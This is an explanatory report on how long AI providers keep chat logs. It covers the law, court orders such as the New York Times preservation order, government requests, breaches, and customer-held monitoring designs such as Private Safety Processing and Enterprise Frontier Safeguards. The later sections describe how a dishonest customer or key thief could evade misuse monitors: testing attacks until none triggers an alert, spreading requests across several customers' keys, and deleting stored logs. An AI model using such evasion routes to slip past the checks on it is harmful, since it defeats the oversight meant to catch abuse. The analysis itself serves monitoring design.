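Italy's data protection regulator fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in November 2024, in the best-known European decision against an AI chatbot. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) lists the alleged violations, including training models without a legal basis, an inadequate privacy policy, missing age checks and an unreported data breach. None concerned how long OpenAI kept chats.

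The Court of Rome annulled Italy's fine against OpenAI on 18 March 2026. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary during the investigation, and the court held that Italy should therefore have passed the case to Ireland. It did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Irish regulator may now take up that question, but even a full ruling might not settle how long a provider may keep conversations.

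### Minimum periods and rules outside Europe

Some laws require organisations to keep records for a minimum time, but none of those below clearly requires an AI provider to store everyone's conversations.

| Rule | Records covered | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | All personal data | None | As long as the purpose requires |
| CNIL's recommendation | Logs of access to data | 6 months | Usually 1 year, sometimes 3 or more |
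| EU AI Act | Automatic logs of high-risk AI systems | 6 months | Set by the GDPR for personal data |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network logs | 6 months | None in this rule |
| California's privacy law | Consumers' personal information | None | As long as "reasonably necessary" |
| US health privacy rules | Required compliance documents | 6 years | None in this rule |

The AI Act's minimum has not taken effect yet. For high-risk uses such as screening job applicants and assessing people's credit, it was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment moved this to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

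A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because someone could misuse it. An employer that builds a hiring tool on the same model may have to keep logs, but those logs need to record events that help people trace how the system worked, not necessarily full conversations. The six-month rule doesn't apply where data protection law requires something different. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in summer 2026 that these were still under negotiation.

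China's rule, in force since 2017, applies to companies that run networks. It covers records of how a network operated and of security incidents, so a provider could comply by keeping connection records but not every prompt. A provider operating in China would break the rule if it deleted all its logs after 30 days.

California's limit on retention resembles the GDPR's. A business may not keep personal information longer than is reasonably necessary for each purpose it has disclosed, and it must tell people how long it will keep the information or how it decides. It may refuse a request to delete information that it reasonably needs for security. This exception helps a provider keep the records of a user it suspects, but the provider would still have to explain why it needed other users' records.

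HIPAA, the US health privacy rules, applies to hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but not to what someone at home tells a chatbot about an illness. It requires these organizations to keep documents such as security policies for at least six years, but it doesn't require an AI provider to keep patients' conversations that long. A hospital that sends patient data to an AI provider needs a contract limiting what the provider does with it. Anthropic offers such contracts, but they cover its most capable models only in certain configurations.

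## Who else can obtain the logs once they exist?

Courts, police and intelligence agencies can obtain conversations that an AI provider has stored. Governments still ask for chats fairly rarely. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026. Courts have issued orders for more than 100 million chat logs in a single copyright lawsuit. A short retention period limits what outsiders can get, but it can't guarantee that logs will be deleted on schedule, because a court can stop the provider from deleting them.

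### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build AI products, and other news publishers later joined. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence, but OpenAI was deleting some of them under its normal rules.

In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected, citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world, and by May it still hadn't said whether it would set those chats aside without an order. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), the judge ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require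 it.

Wang rejected OpenAI's request to reconsider three days later. In its formal objection in June, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, pointed out that the order covered temporary chats, as well as API text that OpenAI normally deleted after 30 days. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR) because OpenAI had never stored their text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that neither company has addressed whether a similar lawsuit could reach logs in a customer's own cloud.

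On 9 October 2025, Judge Wang filed an order ending OpenAI's duty to keep new text as of 26 September. Willison (2025) explains in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that the logs already saved remained available for the case, and that OpenAI still had to keep data on certain accounts. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) adds that the company no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. The Times still wanted OpenAI to keep some other users' data from April to September.

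Suppose an American user deleted a chat on 1 June 2025. OpenAI would normally have erased it by about 1 July, but it might still have had a copy in late October. A promise to delete text after 30 days therefore holds only if no court orders the provider to keep it.

A shorter retention period gives only limited protection against an order like this. Less old text exists when the order arrives, but from then on the log grows by a day every day. The order lasted 136 days, so by the end a provider with a 7-day limit would have had 143 days of text, and one with a 30-day limit 166. The extra text might not have helped to catch slow misuse, because OpenAI had to keep it separate.

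### From 20 million chats to 88 million more

The publishers also wanted to read conversations that OpenAI had kept in the normal way. The Decoder reported that they asked to search 120 million and that OpenAI offered 20 million instead. OpenAI later fought an order to hand over the 20 million. These were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample excluded conversations from business versions of ChatGPT and the API.

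Most of these chats were more than a year old when the dispute began. OpenAI still had them because it normally keeps ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them, so a user who regularly deleted chats would have had fewer in the sample.

Stuckey, speaking for OpenAI, said the company removed identifying details before handing over the chats. A district court upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). De-identification protects someone who asked for a recipe much better than someone who described their own divorce, because the details of a story can identify a person without a name.

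In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, claiming that it had deleted logs and had concealed for two years that it could search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of invading the privacy of people unconnected with the case (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026).

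OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI uses the figure to argue that copying is rare. Almost everyone in the sample therefore had a chat handed over that contained no copied article. The publishers can reply that the other chats could still matter, because ChatGPT may replace a visit to a newspaper's website without copying a sentence. At the start of November, the two sides were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

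Someone suing a ChatGPT user can also send OpenAI a civil subpoena. Under a policy published in April, OpenAI produces only what the law permits and notifies the user first where it can (OpenAI, 2026).

### How governments get logs

The Stored Communications Act is the main American law governing when companies may disclose customers' stored messages and records. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act requires police to get a warrant for prompts and replies. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the data that passes between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though nobody reads it at the other end. They have also treated search queries as the content of such communications, and a prompt closely resembles a query.

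Pfefferkorn thinks the government probably agrees, because an agent who sought ChatGPT records in 2025 cited the Act. But Pfefferkorn admits the agent may simply have reused a form written for email. Some of the protection therefore depends on company policy. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before giving police any content, while xAI asks for "appropriate legal process", which could include a subpoena.

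The table describes the main American procedures, largely as OpenAI (2026) applies them.

| Procedure | What the government can get |
|---|---|
| Subpoena or court order | Name, email address, payment details and other non-content records |
| Search warrant | Prompts, replies and uploaded files |
| Emergency request | Data the provider thinks necessary to prevent death or serious injury |
| National Security Letter | Limited information about a user's identity |
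| Order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Content and other records |
| Preservation request | Nothing at first, but the provider saves the data for 90 days, renewable for another 90 |

Preservation requests matter most for the retention period. Police can use one to save a suspect's records while they apply for a warrant, without making the provider keep everyone else's. In the invented payroll case, suppose the company finds the break-in on day 45 and the police contact the provider the next day. A provider with a 30-day log can keep the day-22 question until day 226, but it deleted the day-1 question two weeks before the police made contact.

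American authorities may be able to obtain logs even when they are stored abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US provider must produce data it controls wherever the servers are. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, which tells foreign police to request data through diplomatic or similar channels. This arrangement may offer less protection against an American warrant if OpenAI's US company also controls the Irish company's data.

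### The first known warrants

In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known federal search warrant for ChatGPT user data. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes the case. The administrator of several child abuse websites had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared specific prompts and replies. The government didn't know who the administrator was, so it asked OpenAI to identify the account behind those prompts. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data. According to Gizmodo, the prompts seemed unrelated to the crimes.

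The FBI later obtained a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI with a warrant, but in that case it already knew whose account it wanted.

The ChatGPT warrant was narrow because the exchanges were distinctive enough to point to one person. Pfefferkorn worries about broader "reverse prompt warrants", in which police ask for the names of everyone who typed a certain thing. In the payroll case, police might request every account that had asked about weaknesses in that software, and so collect the names of many honest administrators. A year of logs would give them far more of these names than a month of logs.

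After Google began answering "geofence" warrants, a type of reverse warrant that covers everyone who was near a certain place at a certain time, they quickly grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the US. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. OpenAI requires each request to identify the account "unambiguously", which would rule out most reverse warrants if OpenAI held to it.

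### How often governments ask

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts every six months. The table gives the requests each company received.

| Company and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

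Requests to OpenAI rose about elevenfold, from 71 in the second half of 2024 to 794 in the first half of 2026, which is still very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content in response to 62 of 75 requests, affecting 84 accounts, but disclosed data in only one of ten emergencies. Anthropic received no requests in the first half of 2025 and 22 in the second half, when it also received seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts.

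These counts leave out national security demands, which the companies are allowed to report only in ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249, and Anthropic's for all of 2024 was 0 to 99, so readers can't tell whether either company received any. Both companies notify users about ordinary requests unless the law forbids it or there is an exceptional reason not to, such as an emergency.

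### What providers report themselves

Providers send far more reports to the authorities than they receive requests from them. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 for every government request. Anthropic made 15,079, of which 12,614 came from matching files against known abuse images, which doesn't require the user's conversation history. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible abuse material for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

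Providers make other reports voluntarily, without a request from any agency. A provider may go to the police if it believes someone is in danger. It may also share what its investigators find, as Anthropic did when it told government authorities about the virology platform that used ZDR to hide its activity.

The most disputed decision not to report a user to the police concerned someone who later carried out a mass shooting in Canada. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered telling the police. They decided not to because they saw no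 "credible and imminent planning".

The Peak relays a Wall Street Journal report that several employees disagreed at the time and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the police about chats describing gun violence. OpenAI has argued that reporting too readily also causes harm, since a visit from the police can be distressing. But O'Leary acknowledged that OpenAI would report the same account under its newer criteria, which no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack.

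Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have warned the police when it closed the account.

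Keeping everyone's text for longer would not have changed that decision, because OpenAI's reviewers already had chats that worried some of its staff. The case is better evidence for keeping flagged content. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March the AI minister asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the previous year, which OpenAI can do only for messages it still has.

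In the same case, OpenAI's system for detecting returning users missed a second ChatGPT account belonging to Van Rootselaar. OpenAI found the account only after the attacker's name became public, and then told the police. Finding an account from a name requires registration or payment records, but not necessarily old conversations.

British Columbia's information and privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February about its chatbot's interactions with the attacker, Van Rootselaar, partly to examine whether the chatbot's answers could influence behaviour. The commissioner ordered OpenAI in September to produce the information, and OpenAI is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

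### What a thief could take

Stored chats can also leak without any legal demand. In March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database containing chat histories open to the internet.

How much a thief can take depends on the retention period and how long the thief stays in the system. A thief who copies a 30-day log once gets 30 days of conversations, while one who stays another 14 days and copies new text as it arrives gets 44 days. The table shows this total for the dwell times from network break-ins described earlier.

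| Retention period | Copied once | Intruder stays 14 days | Intruder stays 393 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 days of chats | 21 | 400 |
| 30 days | 30 | 44 | 423 |
| 365 days | 365 | 379 | 758 |

A one-year log exposes about 12 times as much as a 30-day log to a thief who copies it once, but less than twice as much to a spy who stays for 393 days. Short retention therefore helps much less against the spy, but it still protects most people who stopped using the service before the spy arrived, because a 30-day log would contain nothing from them.

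Flagged content needs separate protection because it is kept longer and includes the conversations that could do the most harm if the wrong people obtained them. A thief might want the working attack code in it, or blackmail someone whose innocent questions a classifier had marked as suspicious.

### Does fear of access change what people ask?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argues that people would hold back from using AI to learn or seek help if their chats had no privacy protection. It gives the example of someone asking how to escape an abusive relationship. The argument is plausible, but EFF offers no measurements of the effect.

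The available evidence mostly concerns organisations. After the preservation order in the Times case, The Decoder reported that some companies considered the order a possible breach of contract by OpenAI, and experts advised users not to give ChatGPT sensitive information. After Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models, many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of AI reasoning, refused to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

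These reactions show that retention affects which organisations use a model, but they leave open whether it also stops individuals from asking about an illness or a protest. OpenAI could check by comparing the share of medical, legal and political questions before and after news of the preservation order spread.

### The arguments for short and long retention

Civil liberties groups want providers to store less because a provider can't hand over what it doesn't have. Pfefferkorn says of user data, "if you keep it, they will come". CyberInsider reports that Proton VPN, a service that hides its users' network addresses, has received 458 binding orders to identify users since 2017 and has disclosed nothing because it doesn't keep the necessary records. A promise to resist improper requests protects users less than not keeping the data, since the provider may lose in court or change its mind.

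Users also can't predict which of the questions they ask today will interest a future government. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would fight a warrant for prompts about protests, abortion or immigration status. A prosecutor who became interested a year later couldn't obtain text that the provider had deleted after 30 days.

Supporters of retention can reply that Proton VPN doesn't need to know what its customers did last week, whereas an AI provider with no records could never connect the two payroll questions. Records can also help falsely accused users. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. A reviewer who can read the disputed conversation is more likely to spot a mistaken ban. This is a good reason to keep the text behind each ban until the appeal period ends, but not to keep everyone's text.

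The public safety case for keeping logs longer is that victims often discover harm late. Espionage inside a network, for example, typically goes undiscovered for about four months. If investigators still had the attacker's early questions, they could learn what the attacker was planning and perhaps identify other victims.

The best reply is that police and providers can preserve evidence more selectively. Police can have a known suspect's records preserved for up to 180 days, and providers can keep flagged content for longer. Keeping a year of everyone's text would add billions of conversations in which nobody has found anything wrong. EU judges rejected similar blanket storage of phone and internet records.

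That reply doesn't cover an attacker whose requests no classifier flagged and whose victim takes four months to notice. Logs kept for only 30 days would be gone before the police could ask the provider to preserve them. No provider appears to have published how often victims or police ask about activity whose logs it has already deleted, but providers could start counting such requests now without keeping any text for longer.

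## Can misuse be caught if the provider does not hold business customers' conversations?

Misuse can probably still be caught, as long as the customer wants it caught. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were introducing systems in which software looks for misuse across many requests while the business customer keeps control of the text. These systems should work well against someone who has stolen a customer's key. They are much weaker when the customer is the attacker, or when a campaign runs through several customers that each hold only part of the log.

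### Why businesses want to keep their text

A law firm's prompts may contain privileged material, meaning confidential exchanges with clients that courts normally can't demand. If an outside company's staff read this material, an opponent might argue that the firm had given up that protection. A bank's prompts may describe an unannounced merger, and a drug company's may describe patients harmed by a medicine. Anthropic found that many regulated customers want a person to check alerts, but that strict rules on who may see such information require that person to be one of their own staff.

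Vendor approval is a more routine obstacle. If an AI provider stores a customer's text, the customer has to treat the provider as another company trusted with its data. It may then have to update its own clients' contracts and notify every client before it can use a new model. Some firms have also promised their clients confidentiality. Snowflake, which stores and analyses other companies' data, promises it to every customer.

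Hospitals don't necessarily need zero data retention (ZDR) to meet their legal obligations. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a separate arrangement for patient data, which allows storage with encryption, access controls and audit logs. The document says customers who use this arrangement don't also need ZDR. A hospital may still prefer ZDR because it leaves no stored copy that someone could steal or demand.

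### The dispute over the June rule

Many businesses use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several developers and is run by Amazon's cloud division, AWS. With earlier Claude models, the text of these businesses' conversations never left AWS. According to the security analysts at Securosis, regulated companies and European organisations chose Bedrock over dealing directly with a model's developer because of that guarantee.

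Anthropic's 30-day rule ended the guarantee for its newest models in June 2026. To use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock, customers had to turn on a setting that sent their prompts and the model's replies to Anthropic, whose terms included human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) noted that Bedrock offered no other setting for these models. Securosis accused AWS of breaking its deal with customers and argued that Bedrock without the guarantee was just Anthropic's own service with fewer features.

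The ARC Prize Foundation had no clients' secrets to protect, but it refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because its private questions measure reasoning only while they stay private.

Anthropic wrote in its August risk assessment, quoted by Axios, that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". About a week later, on 19 August, OpenAI promised to keep offering ZDR on its most capable models and previewed a new monitoring system. Anthropic announced its own alternative on 1 September. Competition may have hurried the announcement, but most of the design work must have come earlier, because Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers. Help Net Security reports that eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, had worked on the design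 for months.

AWS has since changed its arrangement too. AWS itself now stores text from Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, lets its own staff review what a classifier flags, and does not share the text with Anthropic, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The temporary zero-data-retention (ZDR) exception for eligible Bedrock customers ends on 31 December 2026, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*.

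### How the two systems work

With OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, the text goes into storage that the customer controls after the model answers a request. OpenAI is also developing an option to keep the text on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. Automated software examines related exchanges together. If it finds a suspicious pattern, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates with its own records and can choose to show OpenAI some of the text, for example to appeal.

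Anthropic's system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), sends the text to the customer's account with a cloud company after Claude answers a request. The customer sets the access rules and pays for the storage. Automated systems then examine recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of a stolen key. When they find something, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or replies, according to Pogorelec. The customer's security staff retrieve the case and look up the conversations in their own storage.

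EFS opened as a public beta in November. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Customer's systems, or encrypted on OpenAI's | Customer's cloud account |
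| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer |
| What reads the text | OpenAI's automated systems | Automated systems run by Anthropic, or by Amazon or Google on some of their platforms |
| What the AI company learns | Category and severity of each alert | Not stated in its announcement |
| Who reviews alerts | Customer, though OpenAI decides on enforcement | Customer |
| How much history the software examines | Not disclosed | A "rolling window" of undisclosed length |

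Reports differ on how long EFS customers must keep the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the 30-day requirement remains, while The Stack reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies. Both would be right if 30 days is a minimum. A customer could then keep a year of text for its own investigations, although Anthropic's software might still examine only the most recent text.

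Customers give up some features to use EFS. They can't submit large batches of requests to be answered later, because Anthropic would have to store the requests in the meantime. They also can't use the agents that Anthropic hosts for customers.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic keeps flagged text, which would matter to a law firm sending privileged material. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic keeps no copy once the text reaches the customer's storage. But Anthropic also says it may keep flagged exchanges for up to two years "even with ZDR", and the passage makes no exception for EFS. Perhaps the two-year rule applies only to the older form of ZDR, or only to requests that a filter flags as they arrive.

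### Can customers check what the software does?

Both companies promise that their employees cannot read the text, but their software has to read it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* stresses this distinction. In September, it noted that neither company had published an independent audit. Gogia, the analyst quoted by CBINEWS, considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible but thinks the hard part is verifying it. OpenAI planned to release a technical white paper in September but does not appear to have published one.

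Confidential computing could give customers technical assurance, beyond the provider's promise, that their conversations are not being copied. Normally, a server's administrator can copy what is in its memory. With confidential computing, the processor keeps a program's memory encrypted, so an administrator who copies it gets only scrambled data. A related technique, remote attestation, lets customers check which program is running before they send it any text.

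To check a misuse detector, an auditor could first inspect its code, and the customer could record a hash of the approved version. When the provider starts the detector, the processor computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs that hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer's key server verifies the signature and compares the two hashes. If they match, the server releases the decryption key to that program alone. If an employee had altered the detector so that it also copied prompts to a file, the hashes would differ and the server would not release the key.

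In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that such methods give stronger guarantees than company policy alone. Tetali also lists several difficulties, including software updates and appeals.

Updating the detector is awkward because the provider has to do it whenever attackers change their methods. With weekly updates, each customer would have to approve 52 new hashes a year or trust an auditor to approve them. The auditor would also have to see detection rules that the provider wants to hide from attackers.

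Attestation proves which program ran, but not that the program finds misuse well, and customers still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The alerts themselves can also reveal information. For example, OpenAI might infer from a series of severe hacking alerts about a law firm that the firm was handling a break-in for a client. OpenAI's preview mentions neither technique, so customers can't assume that Private Safety Processing uses them.

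### What scores and hashes can replace

Anthropic already keeps classifier results for ZDR customers, so it could add them to a running score for each customer account and keep that score for months. This would help catch a faint campaign like the one in the earlier calculation, which takes far longer to detect than customers seem to be required to keep their text.

The provider's score would show when to investigate, and the customer's staff could then read the flagged sessions if the customer had kept them.

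The payroll user would still get past the score, but software that reads the customer's stored text could connect the two questions if its window covered three weeks.

Anthropic already treats some hashes as compatible with ZDR. One of its features briefly keeps a fingerprint made of hashes to compare a request with the next one. To recognise near-copies, a provider could hash each shingle, or short run of words, instead of the whole prompt. With runs of eight words, a 400-word set of instructions would produce 393 hashes. If an attacker changed one word in the middle, 385 of them would still match, but none would match if the attacker changed every eighth word.

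Hashes are not perfectly private. Anyone who has a list of the hashes and suspects that a customer typed a certain sentence can hash that sentence and look for a match. Mixing a secret key into the calculation would stop someone who stole only the hashes, but not the provider if it held the key.

### A thief with a customer's key

When someone steals a key, the customer and the provider both want to catch the thief, and the customer often has better evidence. It can recognise its own servers' addresses and feed EFS alerts into the software it uses for other security warnings. If the same stolen password opened an employee's email an hour earlier, the customer could see both events, while an AI provider with a 30-day log would see only one.

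A slow response could waste that advantage. An alert sent at 2 a.m. would do little good against a three-hour break-in like the ShinyHunters one if nobody read it until 9. OpenAI could suspend a key as soon as it received a severe alert, but a false alarm could then shut down an honest customer's business. In its announcement, Anthropic says only that the customer's own staff take over after a flag.

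When customers hold the logs, a thief who controls a customer's cloud account may be able to delete the stored conversations and perhaps the alerts. Provider-held logs don't have this weakness. Customers can reduce the risk by keeping the logs in a separate account with different administrators, or in write-once storage, which stops even an administrator from deleting a file before a set date. Anthropic could make one of these a condition of EFS.

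### A dishonest employee

An employer can usually judge its own staff better than an AI provider can. If an employee asks about weaknesses in payroll software and then about remote-access tools, the employer can check whether that person works in security. It also knows the employee's name, while the provider may have only an API key or a scrambled identifier. Many companies already monitor staff for theft and sabotage, and Anthropic found that they now want help extending this monitoring to AI agents.

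The workload depends heavily on the detector's false alarm rate. If the detector raised one false alarm per million sessions, a bank with 50,000 employees who each have two sessions a day would get one every ten days. At the 1.5% rate that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues measured in their harder test, the bank would get 1,500 a day.

A large bank might manage a busy alert queue, but a software firm with 40 employees may have no night staff and no trained investigators. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic designed EFS with a self-selected group of large buyers. Gogia argues similarly that, in OpenAI's system, ZDR moves the work of investigation to the customer without reducing it.

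Employers may also prefer to keep a case quiet. In the insider fraud cases that Cummings and colleagues studied, victims waited months, on average, before telling the police. If an employee used a bank's AI account to attack another company, the bank might dismiss the employee without telling anyone. The other company would not be warned, and the AI provider could not look for the same person on a personal account.

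Thirty days of text would also be too little for many of these cases, since workplace fraud typically lasts a year before anyone finds it. An employer can keep its own logs longer, within the limits of privacy and employment law. Anthropic offers business customers a compliance service that keeps activity records for six years and, by default, keeps transcripts of sessions on employees' machines for the same period. But the service doesn't capture those sessions when ZDR is in effect. A company that chooses ZDR to protect its secrets may therefore have no long record of what its staff did, unless it builds one itself.

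### When the customer is the attacker

Suppose a small consulting firm gets access to EFS and then uses Claude to break into other companies. The firm stores the text, holds the keys and receives the alerts, so it can ignore them. It can also run several versions of the same attack, see which ones trigger an alert, and keep one that doesn't. If Anthropic held the log instead, the firm might learn only that its account had been closed.

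OpenAI's design suits this case better because OpenAI learns the category and severity of each alert and can suspend the firm without its cooperation. But OpenAI would have to decide without reading the conversations, and the firm could claim to be testing its clients' security. On appeal, the firm could show OpenAI only a few harmless conversations.

The most important detail missing from Anthropic's announcement is whether it receives any signal from EFS. If it doesn't, that monitoring can't stop a dishonest customer, and Anthropic would have to rely on the filters that screen each request, which miss slow misuse spread over many sessions. If it does, it faces the same problem as OpenAI.

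Hashes could make a selective appeal harder. As each exchange passed through its servers, the provider would compute a hash of it and store the numbered hash, but no readable text. If the firm later produced its log, the provider could hash every entry and compare the results with the stored hashes. An altered conversation would not match, and a deleted one would leave a numbered hash with no corresponding text. Anthropic calls the text that EFS customers store "Sealed Safety Data", but does not explain in its general documentation on retention whether the seal protects against changes by the customer.

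The firm could still refuse to show anything. The provider could then cut off service, as AWS already reserves the right to do when a customer doesn't answer questions about a suspected violation. Anthropic's software rejects requests to Fable 5 from organisations whose storage settings don't meet the 30-day rule. A similar automatic check could block an EFS customer that withdrew its decryption key or deleted text early, although neither company said in its announcement what happens when the monitoring software can't read the log.

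Providers can also check customers before giving them access. In *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, Anthropic asks organisations to apply so that it can confirm their eligibility, and says that applying doesn't guarantee access. This should keep out many criminals, but would be less reliable against a state that sets up a convincing company.

The check matters most for customers who need help with hacking. Anthropic runs a verification programme for organisations doing cybersecurity work, and it generally requires them to allow data retention so that it can monitor for misuse. But organisations with a retention exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can take part with zero data retention (ZDR). A dishonest organisation that passed both checks could therefore do much of its work without Anthropic keeping any of the text.

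A provider that vets a customer also learns little about the people that customer serves. The virology platform that hid its users' requests kept reaching Claude through partners with ZDR, even after Anthropic banned its accounts. Anthropic plans to support outside products under EFS if they serve eligible customers. That rule would shut out the virology platform only if the partners checked who their users were and reported them honestly.

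### Patterns across different customers

Suppose the payroll user has stolen keys from two companies and asks the first question with one key and the second with the other. An AI provider with a central 30-day log has both questions on day 22 and could in principle connect them. If the customers hold the logs instead, no one has both questions, because each company has only the one asked with its key, which is ordinary by itself.

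OpenAI and Anthropic both describe looking for misuse across accounts, but neither makes clear whether this includes accounts of different customers or only the many accounts that a single customer, such as a large bank, may have. Several customers quoted in Anthropic's announcement stress that their logs stay in their own environment, so comparing those logs with other companies' would be sensitive.

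Keeping a separate running score for each customer would delay detection as much as leaving accounts unlinked. If the attacker rotated among five companies' keys, the faint campaign would take about 835 days to detect instead of 167, and the companies' legitimate traffic would make it take even longer.

Cloud platforms divide the record further. On Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company operates EFS and all the data stays in its systems. An attacker with keys from Amazon, Google and Anthropic would face three separate monitors. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS stores only text that a classifier flags, so it would keep neither payroll question.

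OpenAI could look for patterns in the alerts it receives, but their categories are too broad to reveal much. If 10,000 customers each had a 1% chance of a false hacking alert in a given week, OpenAI would get about 100 false alerts that week, and five more caused by one thief would not stand out.

Fingerprints, or hashes of unusual sequences of words, would be more useful. Each customer's software could send them to a shared program protected by confidential computing. The program would exclude common templates and report a sequence only if it appeared at three or more customers within a month. This could catch a thief who pasted the same instructions into every stolen account. Some of the groups Anthropic caught reused instructions in this way within their own accounts. The system would miss the payroll user, who never repeats a sentence. Neither company has announced a system like this.

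Searching past conversations would also become slower. When researchers described a new kind of attack, the provider would have to send a search program to every customer's storage and rely on each customer to have kept the text. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic will not train its classifiers on EFS conversations, so it would also learn less from past attacks. It would have to train them on misuse by other users, which may look quite different from misuse inside a bank.

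The provider can still hold many other users' conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, and many business customers will stay on standard terms. Attackers who practise on ordinary accounts before using a stolen key may therefore leave logs that the provider can read.

Providers could measure how much misuse they would miss if they separated customers' logs. Anthropic still holds about 30 days of text from businesses on standard terms. It could run the same detector on that text twice, once across all customers and once on each customer separately, and count the known campaigns that only the first run found. If there were few, letting customers hold their own logs would reduce safety only a little, but if there were many, providers would have a strong reason to build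 shared fingerprints before moving more customers to customer-held logs.
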